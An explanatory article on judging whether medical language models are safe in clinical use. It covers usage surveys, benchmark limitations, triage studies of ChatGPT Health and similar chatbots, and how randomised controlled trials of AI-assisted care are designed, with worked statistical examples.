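# Randomised Controlled Trials as the Test of Whether Medical Language Models Are Safe in Clinical Practice

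## What does it mean for a medical language model to be safe to use?

A large language model (LLM, or simply language model) is an AI system that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, including medical writing, and then train it further to give useful answers. The resulting system can discuss a rash, a blood test or a drug interaction in fluent prose. But the same question can get different answers on different occasions, and its phrasing can change how well the model performs, as McKinney, Vu and colleagues explain in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026).

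Doctors and patients already use medical language models when they decide what is wrong, how to treat it and where to seek care. Whether this is safe depends on what happens to the patients afterwards. The standard way to answer such questions in medicine is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to a group that receives something new or to a comparison group.

### The main uses, and how common they are

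A medical language model can advise a clinician, who types in a question about a patient, reads the reply and makes the decision, so software in this role is called decision support. A model can also advise a patient directly, usually through a general chatbot on a phone, with no professional to catch a mistake before the patient acts on it. In a third use, the model interviews a patient before a visit and summarises the answers for the clinician, and the danger may come from a question that the interview left out. Many clinicians also use language models to write up their notes, which affects treatment only indirectly.

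Members of the public now commonly use chatbots for health questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports, from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In Britain, *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (King's College London, 2026) reports that 15% of adults have asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 25% have done so in addition to contacting one. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people worldwide bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. This is the company's own count and includes people who want a better exercise routine, so it does not show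 how many medical decisions depend on the answers.

Figures for clinicians are harder to compare, because most surveys don't separate language models from other kinds of AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of US physicians said they used at least one AI application in their practice. The headline figure of 81% also includes those who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. King's College London cites a 2025 survey in which 8% of British GPs used AI for clinical decisions. This lower figure may reflect greater caution or the survey's earlier date.

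Usage logs show more directly how clinicians use these models. OpenEvidence is an AI platform that answers clinicians' medical questions and cites its sources. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the French-language medical site iamedicale.org, summarises a study of the platform published in JAMA in October 2026. The study covered 271 million questions from more than 950,000 US clinicians over two and a half years, and the number active each month had reached 703,000. About 33% of the questions concerned treatment and only 14% diagnosis, although most published evaluations test diagnosis or examination knowledge. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. More importantly, the study did not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to the patients.

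### Safe compared with what?

A language model can usefully be defined as safe in a given use if patients come to no more harm with it than they would have with the care they would otherwise have had. Asking whether a model ever gives harmful advice is not very informative, because the answer is yes for every source of medical advice, including tired doctors and worried parents searching the internet.

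Let R₁ be the risk of harm when a patient's care includes the model, and R₀ the risk for the same patient without it. Safety depends on the difference, R₁ − R₀. The model adds to the risk of harm if this difference is above zero, however impressive its answers look, and adds nothing if it is zero or below.

Much then depends on R₀, which varies a great deal because the care a patient would otherwise have had may be good, poor or none. Among the British adults who had used AI for health advice, a quarter gave long waits for NHS services as one of their main reasons. *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (HealthDay, 2026) reports a US survey in which 27% of recent users said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not. Without AI, some of these people would eventually have seen a doctor, while others would have done nothing.

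Whether a medical chatbot is safe depends partly on what people would do without it. Suppose that 100 people are having a medical emergency, a chatbot wrongly tells 10 of them to wait, and everyone follows its advice. If they would otherwise have phoned a nurse who would wrongly tell 4 of them to wait, the chatbot leaves 6 more people at home who should be in hospital. If they had no nurse to phone and 60 of them would have stayed at home, the chatbot leaves 50 fewer at home. The chatbot's error rate is the same in both cases. "Safe" therefore describes the use of a model among particular patients, and a finding from a well-staffed hospital does not carry over to people at home with no doctor to call, or the reverse.

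Comparing a model only with the care patients have now can make it too easy to call the model safe where that care is bad, since almost anything is better than nothing. It seems better to compare it with the other options a health service could provide. A service that could pay for either a chatbot or a nurse's telephone line should compare those two, whatever its patients have now. Averages can also hide harm to some patients. A tool that prevents ten deaths and causes two lowers the total, but two people die who would otherwise have lived, so a careful study also looks for groups of patients who did worse.

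The comparative definition also guards against reading too much into alarming figures. King's College London found that 21% of people who had used AI for health advice had at some point decided against seeking professional help because of something a chatbot said. That could reflect many missed illnesses or many colds that didn't need a GP. We can't tell which without knowing how those people fared and how similar people fared without a chatbot.

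### The kinds of harm

The most obvious way a model can cause harm is by leading a doctor to take the wrong action. For example, a doctor asks for the dose of an antibiotic, the model gives the usual dose, and the doctor prescribes it to a patient whose failing kidneys cannot clear it.

An omission is harder to spot, because everything in the reply may be true. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an example from a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026). In a case of a patient contemplating suicide, the service did not consistently point to crisis support.

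Under-triage means advising a lower level of care than the patient needs. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the service under-triaged more than half of the emergencies in their written cases, recommending care within 24 to 48 hours for patients who should have gone to an emergency department at once. OpenAI has since reported that newer models are better at recognising urgent cases.

Needless escalation is the opposite of under-triage. For example, a chatbot might send someone with a tension headache to hospital, where they lose a night's sleep, have a scan they did not need and take up a place in the queue. This is often the safer error for an individual patient. But a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage and would still be useless, so a fair test has to count both errors.

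Finally, wrong advice can mislead a human who would have done better alone. For example, a doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung might cancel the scan after reading a confident reply that a strained muscle is more likely. Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice automation bias. Doctors are least able to catch errors outside their own field, and in the JAMA study, between 35% and 88% of their questions, depending on specialty, were outside it. Errors can also come from the user. Ranji describes a trial in which members of the public gave a model incomplete information or misread its reply, and so ended up with much worse advice than the model produced when it had the full case.

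This last kind of harm arises from the interaction between the software and the person using it, so nobody can measure safety by studying the model alone.

### Why not just compare users with non-users?

A clinic might buy a language model to advise its doctors and let each doctor decide whether to use it. After a year, the manager might compare the number of serious complications within a month of the visit among 1,000 patients whose doctors used the tool and 1,000 whose doctors did not.

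Suppose also that the tool has no effect. Younger patients have a 2% risk of a complication and older patients a 10% risk, with or without it. The keen doctors are recent graduates, who mostly see younger patients in this clinic.

| Group of 1,000 patients | Younger (2% risk) | Older (10% risk) | Expected complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen doctors, with the tool | 800 | 200 | 36 |
| Other doctors, without the tool | 200 | 800 | 84 |
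| Either group, if chance decides | about 500 | about 500 | about 60 |

Age explains the whole difference between 36 complications and 84, but the manager concludes that the tool more than halves the danger. Statisticians call this confounding. Something that differs between the groups also affects the outcome, so people can mistake its effect for the tool's.

Confounding can also make a good tool look bad. If doctors use the model mainly when a case puzzles them, its users will have harder patients and worse results. Confounding also arises when members of the public use chatbots. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over, as did 48% of people with upper incomes and 28% of those with lower incomes. Younger and richer people tend to be healthier anyway, so a simple comparison of users with non-users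 would make the chatbots look better than they are.

Because the clinic records age, the manager could compare patients within the same age group, and in this example the false benefit would disappear. But the clinic does not record how thorough each doctor is, or the slight unease that made one of them look something up, so no analysis can adjust for these differences.

In a randomised trial, a computer assigns each patient who agrees to take part to one of two arms, with an equal chance of either. The doctor has the tool for that visit in one arm and works as usual in the other, called the control arm. (Trials often randomise doctors instead, since doctors may carry what they learn from one patient to the next.) The assignment does not depend on the doctor's keenness or the patient's age, so both arms end up with roughly the same mix of young and old patients, easy and puzzling cases, and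 everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The control arm therefore provides the estimate of R₀ that the definition of safety requires.

### Reading the result

Random assignment makes a trial's arms alike only on average. One arm may get a few more frail patients by chance, so the result always has some uncertainty, which researchers usually express as a 95% confidence interval.

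Say the clinic runs its trial with 1,000 patients in each arm, and this time the tool may or may not work. The control arm has 60 complications and the tool arm 45, a difference of 15 fewer per 1,000 patients. For two proportions p₁ and p₀, from arms of n patients each, the usual approximate interval is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

With proportions of 0.045 and 0.060, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35 fewer complications per 1,000 patients to about 5 more. The trial's data are therefore consistent with a tool that prevents many complications, has no effect, or does slight harm. Strictly, the 95% describes the method used to calculate the interval. As McKinney and colleagues put it, if researchers repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

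The lack of a significant difference in this trial does not show that the model is safe, because the interval still allows for as many as 5 extra complications per 1,000 patients. Whether to accept that possibility is a medical judgement, not a statistical one. With 10,000 patients in each arm and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between about 21 and about 9 fewer complications per 1,000, and would no longer include slight harm. In a very large trial, however, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so a significant result is not necessarily clinically important.

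### The stages of evidence

Nobody should begin with a trial on patients, since a model that fails on paper has no business in a clinic. McKinney and colleagues describe tiers of evidence that rise from tests on past data, through silent running (the model works on live cases but does not influence care), to randomised comparison with routine care. In somewhat finer steps, the usual order is this:

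1. A benchmark scores the model on a fixed set of questions or cases with agreed answers, often in the style of a medical licensing examination.
2. A vignette study presents a written patient case, either to the model alone or to a person who has the model's help, and asks what to do next.
3. In a patient-actor study, somebody plays a patient from a script, and the model has to draw out the relevant facts in conversation.
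4. Supervised first use brings in real patients, with a clinician who checks the output and can step in before it does damage.
5. A randomised trial compares what happens to patients, or to their care, with the tool and without it.
6. Monitoring after release looks for harms that were too rare for the trial to catch, or that appeared only when the model, its users or its patients changed.

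## Why does a high test score not show that a model is safe?

Developers usually announce a medical model with a benchmark score, and these scores are now very high. That is an achievement, but a benchmark only measures how closely a model's answers match the benchmark makers' idea of a good answer, so a model can score higher without making patients any safer.

### How medical benchmarks work

MedQA, one of the earliest medical benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph, and a model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's model Darwin became the first to score 100%, in September 2026. Once several models score near 100%, the test no longer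 distinguishes between them. McKinney and colleagues add that such questions test recall of facts more than usefulness in practice, and often cover a single moment in an illness, whereas real care goes on for days or years.

OpenAI's HealthBench scores language models' replies in medical conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. A criterion might be that the reply tells somebody with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. Another language model, GPT-4.1, marks each reply. OpenAI reported that its own models' scores rose from 32% (GPT-4o) to 67% (GPT-5). A reply can lose marks for poor communication as well as for bad medicine, so a score of 67% doesn't mean that a third of the replies were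 dangerous.

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions. About a third of its examples come from doctors who were trying to make the models fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and internet access. The same model scored 48.1 outside that product, so the software around a model can matter about as much as the model. By mid-2026, the top score on LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* page, which collects developers' results, was 66.0, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The doctors may have scored low partly because busy doctors write short replies, while a checklist gives more points to replies that mention everything.

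A benchmark can also measure potential harm directly. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 test cases from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice about a patient. They changed enough details to protect the patients, and made ten further variants of each case by altering facts that should not affect the advice. They then listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take across the cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug.

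Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action with a rating of 7 or more counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one with a rating of 3 or less counts as a harm of commission. The error is severe at the ends of the scale (1 or 9), moderate at 2 or 8, and mild at 3 or 7. To keep one alarmed rater from deciding the result, an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. The overall score combines precision, the share of the model's recommendations that the experts thought appropriate, with recall, the share of the needed actions that it recommended, and severe errors weigh more in both:

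F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model can't do well on this by recommending everything, which ruins its precision, or by recommending almost nothing, which ruins its recall.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a reader to notice. The four clinical tools did best. Every model did worse on variants of the cases, even though the right advice was the same.

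These figures describe what could happen if a doctor blindly followed the model's reply as a complete plan. The automatic grader was also strict, and often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would carry a potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases, which is worse than any model they tested. This comparison is useful but sets a low standard, because the real patients already had a doctor who was asking for help.

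### The strongest simulated results

Some studies require the model to gather information itself. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes one such study, which Microsoft published in *Science* that month. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians who had reference materials. It also reports 80% against 47% on more typical emergency cases. These large differences are hard to attribute to memorised examination facts, since the system had to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

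*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's AMIE on conversation as well as diagnosis. Trained patient-actors played out 159 scenarios written with clinicians in Canada, Britain and India. Each actor consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists then judged the conversations and the diagnoses. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', and it did better on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures and 25 of the actors' 26, which included empathy and communication.

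To find out where AMIE's advantage came from, Tu and colleagues also gave it the transcripts of the doctors' conversations. It diagnosed the cases about as well from those as from its own. So AMIE was roughly as good as the doctors at getting information from patients and better at interpreting it. The comparison was still somewhat unfair to the doctors, who rarely consult by text chat and could not see, hear or examine the patients. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not represent usual practice.

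A later version of AMIE also planned treatment over several visits. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Lievin and colleagues compared it with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios and found its plans non-inferior, meaning no worse by more than a set margin. The journal published the referees' reports, and one referee, a physician, read some of the transcripts and doubted that a real doctor would behave as one of the comparison doctors had. Another pointed out that the study judged doctors from India and Canada partly against British guidelines. A system that matches weak or badly placed doctors may still do worse than the care a patient would really get. (Google has since tried AMIE with real patients.)

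I should not overstate these doubts.

The models outperformed doctors by enough in the Microsoft and Google studies that better comparison doctors might narrow the gaps without closing them. But the studies do not show how strong performance with simulated patients translates into fewer real patients being harmed.

### What a score leaves out

In most benchmarks, somebody has already asked the patient the right questions and written down the facts that matter. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it reached its worst within seconds, which suggests bleeding around the brain. If the chatbot doesn't ask how quickly the headache came on, it can give a sensible answer to what she typed and still miss a haemorrhage.

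Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when the patient's history was complete, and in only 13.8% when it was 20% complete. Real histories can also be wrong. On another benchmark that they cite, average accuracy fell from 71% to 38% when the question included a plausible medical falsehood. Patient-actors make a test more realistic, but they follow a script that someone wrote with the diagnosis in mind, while a real patient may not know which details to mention.

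An ordinary accuracy score also counts all errors alike, so missing meningitis lowers it no more than confusing two harmless rashes. A model can therefore be better than doctors on average without being better where mistakes are most dangerous. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's o1 model beat attending physicians at diagnosing real emergency department cases from written records, but did not list significantly more of the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

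Tests usually include few emergencies. Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions describe one. A model that gets half of these wrong and everything else right scores 99%. Reporting the emergencies separately helps, but 20 cases are too few to reliably reveal less frequent errors. A model that misses 5% of emergencies on average has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of getting all 20 right.

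Benchmarks also don't test how people use a model's answers. In practice, a doctor may spot a mistake or follow it, and a patient may misunderstand good advice. An Oxford trial found that neither benchmark scores nor simulated users predicted how well real people did with a chatbot. Readers also can't rely on a model's stated confidence to tell when it is likely to be wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

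Finally, most scores have no comparison with existing care. HealthBench Professional includes answers from doctors, but these are typed replies to test questions. A doctor in practice can examine the patient, phone a colleague, or ask the patient to come back if a fever hasn't gone. A benchmark score therefore gives no estimate of R₀, the risk of harm without the model.

### How a more accurate model can do more harm

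A simple calculation shows how much these omissions can matter. Let eₖ be the rate at which a model makes errors of kind k, sₖ the harm that such an error does if it reaches the patient, and uₖ the chance that nobody catches it. The expected harm from N answers is

H = N × Σ eₖ × sₖ × uₖ

where the sum runs over the kinds of error. Now take two invented models, each of which gives 1,000 answers. Model A is right 96% of the time and model B 90%. Count a minor error as 1 unit of harm and a serious one as 100.

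| Model and kind of error | Errors | Harm if uncaught | Chance nobody catches it | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, minor | 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 15 |
| A, serious | 10 | 100 | 0.6 | 600 |
| B, minor | 96 | 1 | 0.5 | 48 |
| B, serious | 4 | 100 | 0.3 | 120 |

Model A makes fewer errors than model B (40 against 100), but its expected harm is higher (615 units against 168). A makes a larger number of serious errors, and users catch a smaller share of them, perhaps because A's answers all sound equally confident while B's indicate where they are uncertain. Even if users missed 60% of B's serious errors, as they do with A's, B's expected harm would rise only to 288 units, less than half of A's.

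Which model is safer depends on how much worse a serious error is than a minor one. If the other numbers in the table stay the same, A becomes the safer model once a serious error counts for less than about seven minor ones. A ratio that low seems hard to defend when the serious error is a missed heart attack and the minor one is a needless blood test. It might be reasonable for two kinds of mistake in a patient leaflet, and then A, the more accurate model, would be the better choice.

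An accuracy score gives only the overall error rate, and a benchmark like NOHARM adds an estimate of how severe the errors are. The chance that nobody catches an error depends on who is using the model, how busy they are and what they already know, so no test of the model alone can measure it. If patients used both models at home and caught none of the errors, the totals would be 1,030 and 496, even though neither model had changed.

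### The test of ChatGPT Health

The best-known safety test of 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret even a direct study of dangerous errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT Health in the days after OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026. The study used 60 vignettes based on 30 scenarios, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as blood results. It ran each vignette in 16 forms, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious.

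For each of the resulting 960 messages, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the right answers from clinical guidelines. When the only right answer was the emergency department, the chatbot chose a lower level of care in 33 of 64 responses (52%). It also recommended too much care in 65% of the responses for patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

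Some failures followed no sensible pattern. In one case, a 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis helpline appeared for all 16 versions of the message that gave only his symptoms, but for none of the 16 that also included normal blood test results, even though such results are no reason to withhold a suicide helpline.

The 52% figure comes from 64 emergency responses to only four vignettes, which covered two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. If the 64 responses were independent, the usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 64%. But each vignette was presented in 16 forms, so the responses are far from independent and the true uncertainty is much greater. In a separate check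 with stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta, the chatbot did not under-triage in any of its 128 responses. The study is good evidence that the product could repeatedly get a particular emergency wrong, but poor evidence that it missed half of all emergencies.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company replied in eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* that people are meant to use the product in a continuing conversation, where they can add context. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, had thought the chatbot unlikely to do better with the partial accounts that patients give, because their vignettes gave it clear and complete information.

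Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this disagreement. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied two things. The message used either the original clinical wording or a patient's wording with the same facts, and the model either had to pick a letter or could answer in its own words. Two language models then converted the free answers into one of the four levels. These were the rates of under-triage on the four emergency vignettes:

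| Wording of the message | Model picks a letter | Model answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's | 21% | 50% |

So the models seemed to miss between a sixth and a half of the same emergencies, depending on how the researchers asked. The free answers looked worst, though OpenAI's objection might suggest the opposite. But when Fraile Navarro and colleagues read them, they found that every apparent miss in the 50% cell had been labelled "within 24 to 48 hours", and that the advice was usually more urgent than the label. For ketoacidosis, a typical reply told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, to see someone today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A physician reviewed a sample of 23 free answers and rated 20 as safe.

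That physician also disagreed with the answer key about the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues had classed the case as an emergency, but the physician thought care within a day or two was appropriate when the message gave only symptoms. This vignette produced under-triage in every format, and whether that counts as a dangerous failure depends on which doctors judge it.

The retest weakens the headline figure but does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it. OpenAI did not offer it in their region. They acknowledge that a model may really give different advice when it has to pick a letter, so their results can't separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring. About 60% of the free-text answers made the decision to seek emergency care depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a question.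 Current models therefore seek missing information at least some of the time, although Sivanathan and colleagues argue that they don't. But a test that stops after one message can't show whether the patient would reply or whether the model's next answer would be right.

Later models may have improved. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant has. A separate comparison on breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of 50 high-risk scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The 8% represents only four cases, and the lower figures don't measure progress because the cases differ from those in the earlier test.

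### Changing a judgement when the patient changes

A patient who looks stable at noon may be struggling to breathe by evening, and a doctor has to notice that the earlier judgement no longer holds. Benchmarks that ask one question per case don't test whether a model can do this. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) tested it with the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each patient's stay, a model estimated the patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the current record alone and once with its own previous estimate added.

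Showing a model the previous risk estimate made its new one less accurate in 46% of comparisons and more accurate in 30%. The average error grew in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested. To check whether the old estimate itself was responsible, they kept the patient's current record fixed and varied the earlier risk they gave the model from 10% to 90%. Going from the lowest figure to the highest raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. The researchers had simply chosen these figures, so they lacked the information that makes it sensible to give a real earlier estimate some weight, which is that it may reflect facts missing from the current record.

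The models responded to new evidence in roughly the right direction. When Zeng and Zhang made a patient's breathing measurements much worse, the estimated risk rose by 45 points on average, and when they made the measurements much better, it fell by 26. Part of this difference arises because a low estimate has little room to fall, but some remained after they allowed for that. A tool like this might be slow to recognise recovery, which could prolong treatment unnecessarily.

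It is unclear how far this applies to the models that doctors use now. Zeng and Zhang tested only small open models, and their main one was barely better than chance at the task to begin with. Given one patient who would need a ventilator and one who wouldn't, it ranked them correctly about 55% of the time. A stronger model might rely less on its old answer, although larger models within the same family did not always do so in this study, and readers could not tell from an ordinary benchmark score which ones did.

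### How much research involves real patients

A benchmark costs little to run and harms nobody if the model fails, so it isn't surprising that researchers have published so many. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, or more than three a day, using language models to help search for and classify them. Of these, 1,704 used examination-style tasks and 1,857 used simulated scenarios. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30.

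The models beat humans in 33% of the 1,046 direct comparisons that Chen and colleagues counted, but the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had. Many of the models are now out of date, so the 33% is a poor guide to what current models can do. A more lasting problem is that only 1,048 of the 4,609 studies used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

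## How is a trial of AI-assisted care designed and run?

Randomised trials of medical language models have become much more common. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found 74 reports of 73 trials published up to April 2026, 64 of which had appeared since the start of 2025. All but one tested a language model. Half of the trials had 100 participants or fewer, and 17 reports used written cases or standardised scenarios instead of real visits. Random assignment protects a trial from confounding, but its designers still have to decide what to test, on whom, against what, and how to count harm, and a bad decision can make a dangerous tool look safe or a good one look useless.

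Suppose a regional health service runs 60 general practices. A patient with a new symptom phones the practice, and a receptionist books an appointment, passes the call to a nurse or tells the patient to call an ambulance. The lines are busy, so the service may buy a chatbot that would interview patients on the practice's website and recommend one of four levels of care: stay at home, see a doctor this week, see a doctor today, or go to an emergency department now. Before buying it, the service wants to know whether patients would come to more harm with the chatbot than with the phone line.

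### What is under test?

Testing the model alone, with a researcher typing in each patient's history, would make the trial easiest to run, but it would leave out other parts of the product that the service would be buying. These include the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), a web page and perhaps a medical library that the model searches. All of these can affect the quality of the advice, as can the way users enter information. Ko and colleagues cite findings that a model's accuracy can vary by 8% to 50% with the wording of a question, and by 5% to 18% with the order of the same facts.

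The trial should therefore test the whole package in the form that patients would later get. An ethics committee might sensibly ask for a nurse to read every conversation within the hour. The trial would then test the chatbot and the nurse together, so its result would no longer apply if the service later dropped the nurse to save money.

The designers also have to decide what happens when patients type something the chatbot can't use. Some will write in another language, describe a child's symptoms as if they were their own, or type "chest pain" and close the page. None of the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed fully described how the researchers handled poor or missing input. In the triage trial, a nurse phones anyone who mentions a listed danger sign and then stops replying. The nurse is also part of the package being tested, so a service that buys the package has to keep that role.

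In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) add that researchers should explain where the tool fits into a patient's care, since the same system could replace, assist or check a human decision. Here the chatbot replaces the receptionist's decision, although patients can ignore its advice and phone the practice at any time.

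### Whom to randomise

A trial can randomise individual patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomising patients gives the most precise answer for a given number of patients, but it risks contamination, in which people in the control arm get the tool or pick up its lessons. For example, a doctor who may use a language model only for patients in one arm might learn from it to ask a patient with a swollen calf about recent long flights, and later ask a control patient the same question. This makes the arms more alike, so the trial underestimates the model's effect. A doctor could also carry over bad habits from a misleading model, in which case the trial would underestimate its harm.

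If the trial randomises doctors, each doctor has the tool for all of their patients or for none, though a control doctor may still ask a colleague who has the tool to look something up. Randomising whole clinics reduces this sharing between arms. McKinney and colleagues describe trials in this field as randomising clinicians or institutions.

The service running the triage trial uses cluster randomisation, assigning whole practices rather than individual patients, with 30 practices in each arm. If it randomised patients, relatives in different arms would share the link to the chatbot. More seriously, if the chatbot kept a fifth of its users off the phone, the queue would also get shorter for control patients, who would reach a nurse sooner than in a practice without a chatbot. The control arm would then no longer give a fair estimate of R₀, the risk without the tool.

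Randomising whole practices means the trial needs more patients, because patients of the same practice tend to resemble each other. With only 60 practices, chance could also put most of those that look after nursing homes in one arm. To guard against this, the statistician first pairs practices of similar size and patient age, then randomly chooses which of each pair gets the chatbot.

Cluster randomisation can also reintroduce confounding, because everyone knows a practice's arm before its patients join the trial. An anxious receptionist at a chatbot practice might leave frail patients out of the study. A chatbot that is open all night might attract people with mild complaints who would never have phoned, and the chatbot arm's results would then look better because its patients were healthier to begin with. To prevent this, the service gives the same short form, with the same opening hours,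 to every patient who contacts any of the 60 practices about a new symptom. Patients fill it in before they reach the chatbot or the phone line, and everyone who completes it and consents counts in the trial.

### What to compare it with

*Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for reviewing the controls used in trials of chatbots for patients. The options include a waiting list, usual care, educational material and a sham chatbot. The choice matters because a chatbot gives people attention and information, and also raises their hopes. If the control group only gets a leaflet, some of the apparent benefit may come from the attention. Druart and colleagues therefore argue that a control may need to match the chatbot's appearance, its interactivity and the time it takes. They also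 warn that a control containing some of the active treatment can hide a real effect.

AI-assisted care looks best when compared with a waiting list, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. A waiting list would also be indefensible in a triage trial, because some of those waiting would be having heart attacks. Internet search is a fair comparison for people who have no medical practice to phone.

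The triage trial should compare the chatbot with usual care, which is the phone line, because the health service is choosing between those two. A trial could instead use a sham chatbot that asks friendly questions for the same length of time and then gives everybody the same general advice about when to see a doctor. This would separate the effect of the model's medical judgement from the effect of having a conversation, which is important when a chatbot treats anxiety or loneliness and the conversation itself might help. In the triage trial, however, the sham could leave patients worse off than the phone line does.

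Usual care now includes other chatbots, since many people already ask them health questions. Some control patients will ask ChatGPT about their symptoms before they phone the service. The researchers allow this, because a ban would be unenforceable and, even if it worked, would make the control group unlike the service's actual patients. Afterwards, they ask patients in both arms what they used.

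### Freezing the model

A drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial, but a commercial language model may change because its developer can alter it without telling anyone. Ko and colleagues point out that a name such as GPT-4 covers several versions that perform differently. The same version can also behave differently on a public website, which may add hidden instructions or a search tool, than through a direct connection for programmers.

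The model's settings also affect its answers. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation that submitted four emergency cases to GPT-4o 250 times each, at five levels of temperature, the setting that controls how much answers vary. When the cases included physical examination findings, accuracy was 100% at the lowest temperature and 89.4% at the highest. The average number of different diagnoses over the repetitions rose from 4.5 at the lowest temperature to about 26 at the highest.

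Researchers who test a chatbot through its public website often can't tell exactly which system they tested. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, named the five chatbots they used and the dates of their questions, but could not independently check which model produced the answers, what instructions it had, or which safety filters were applied. If such a chatbot did well in a trial, nobody could be sure that later patients would get the same system.

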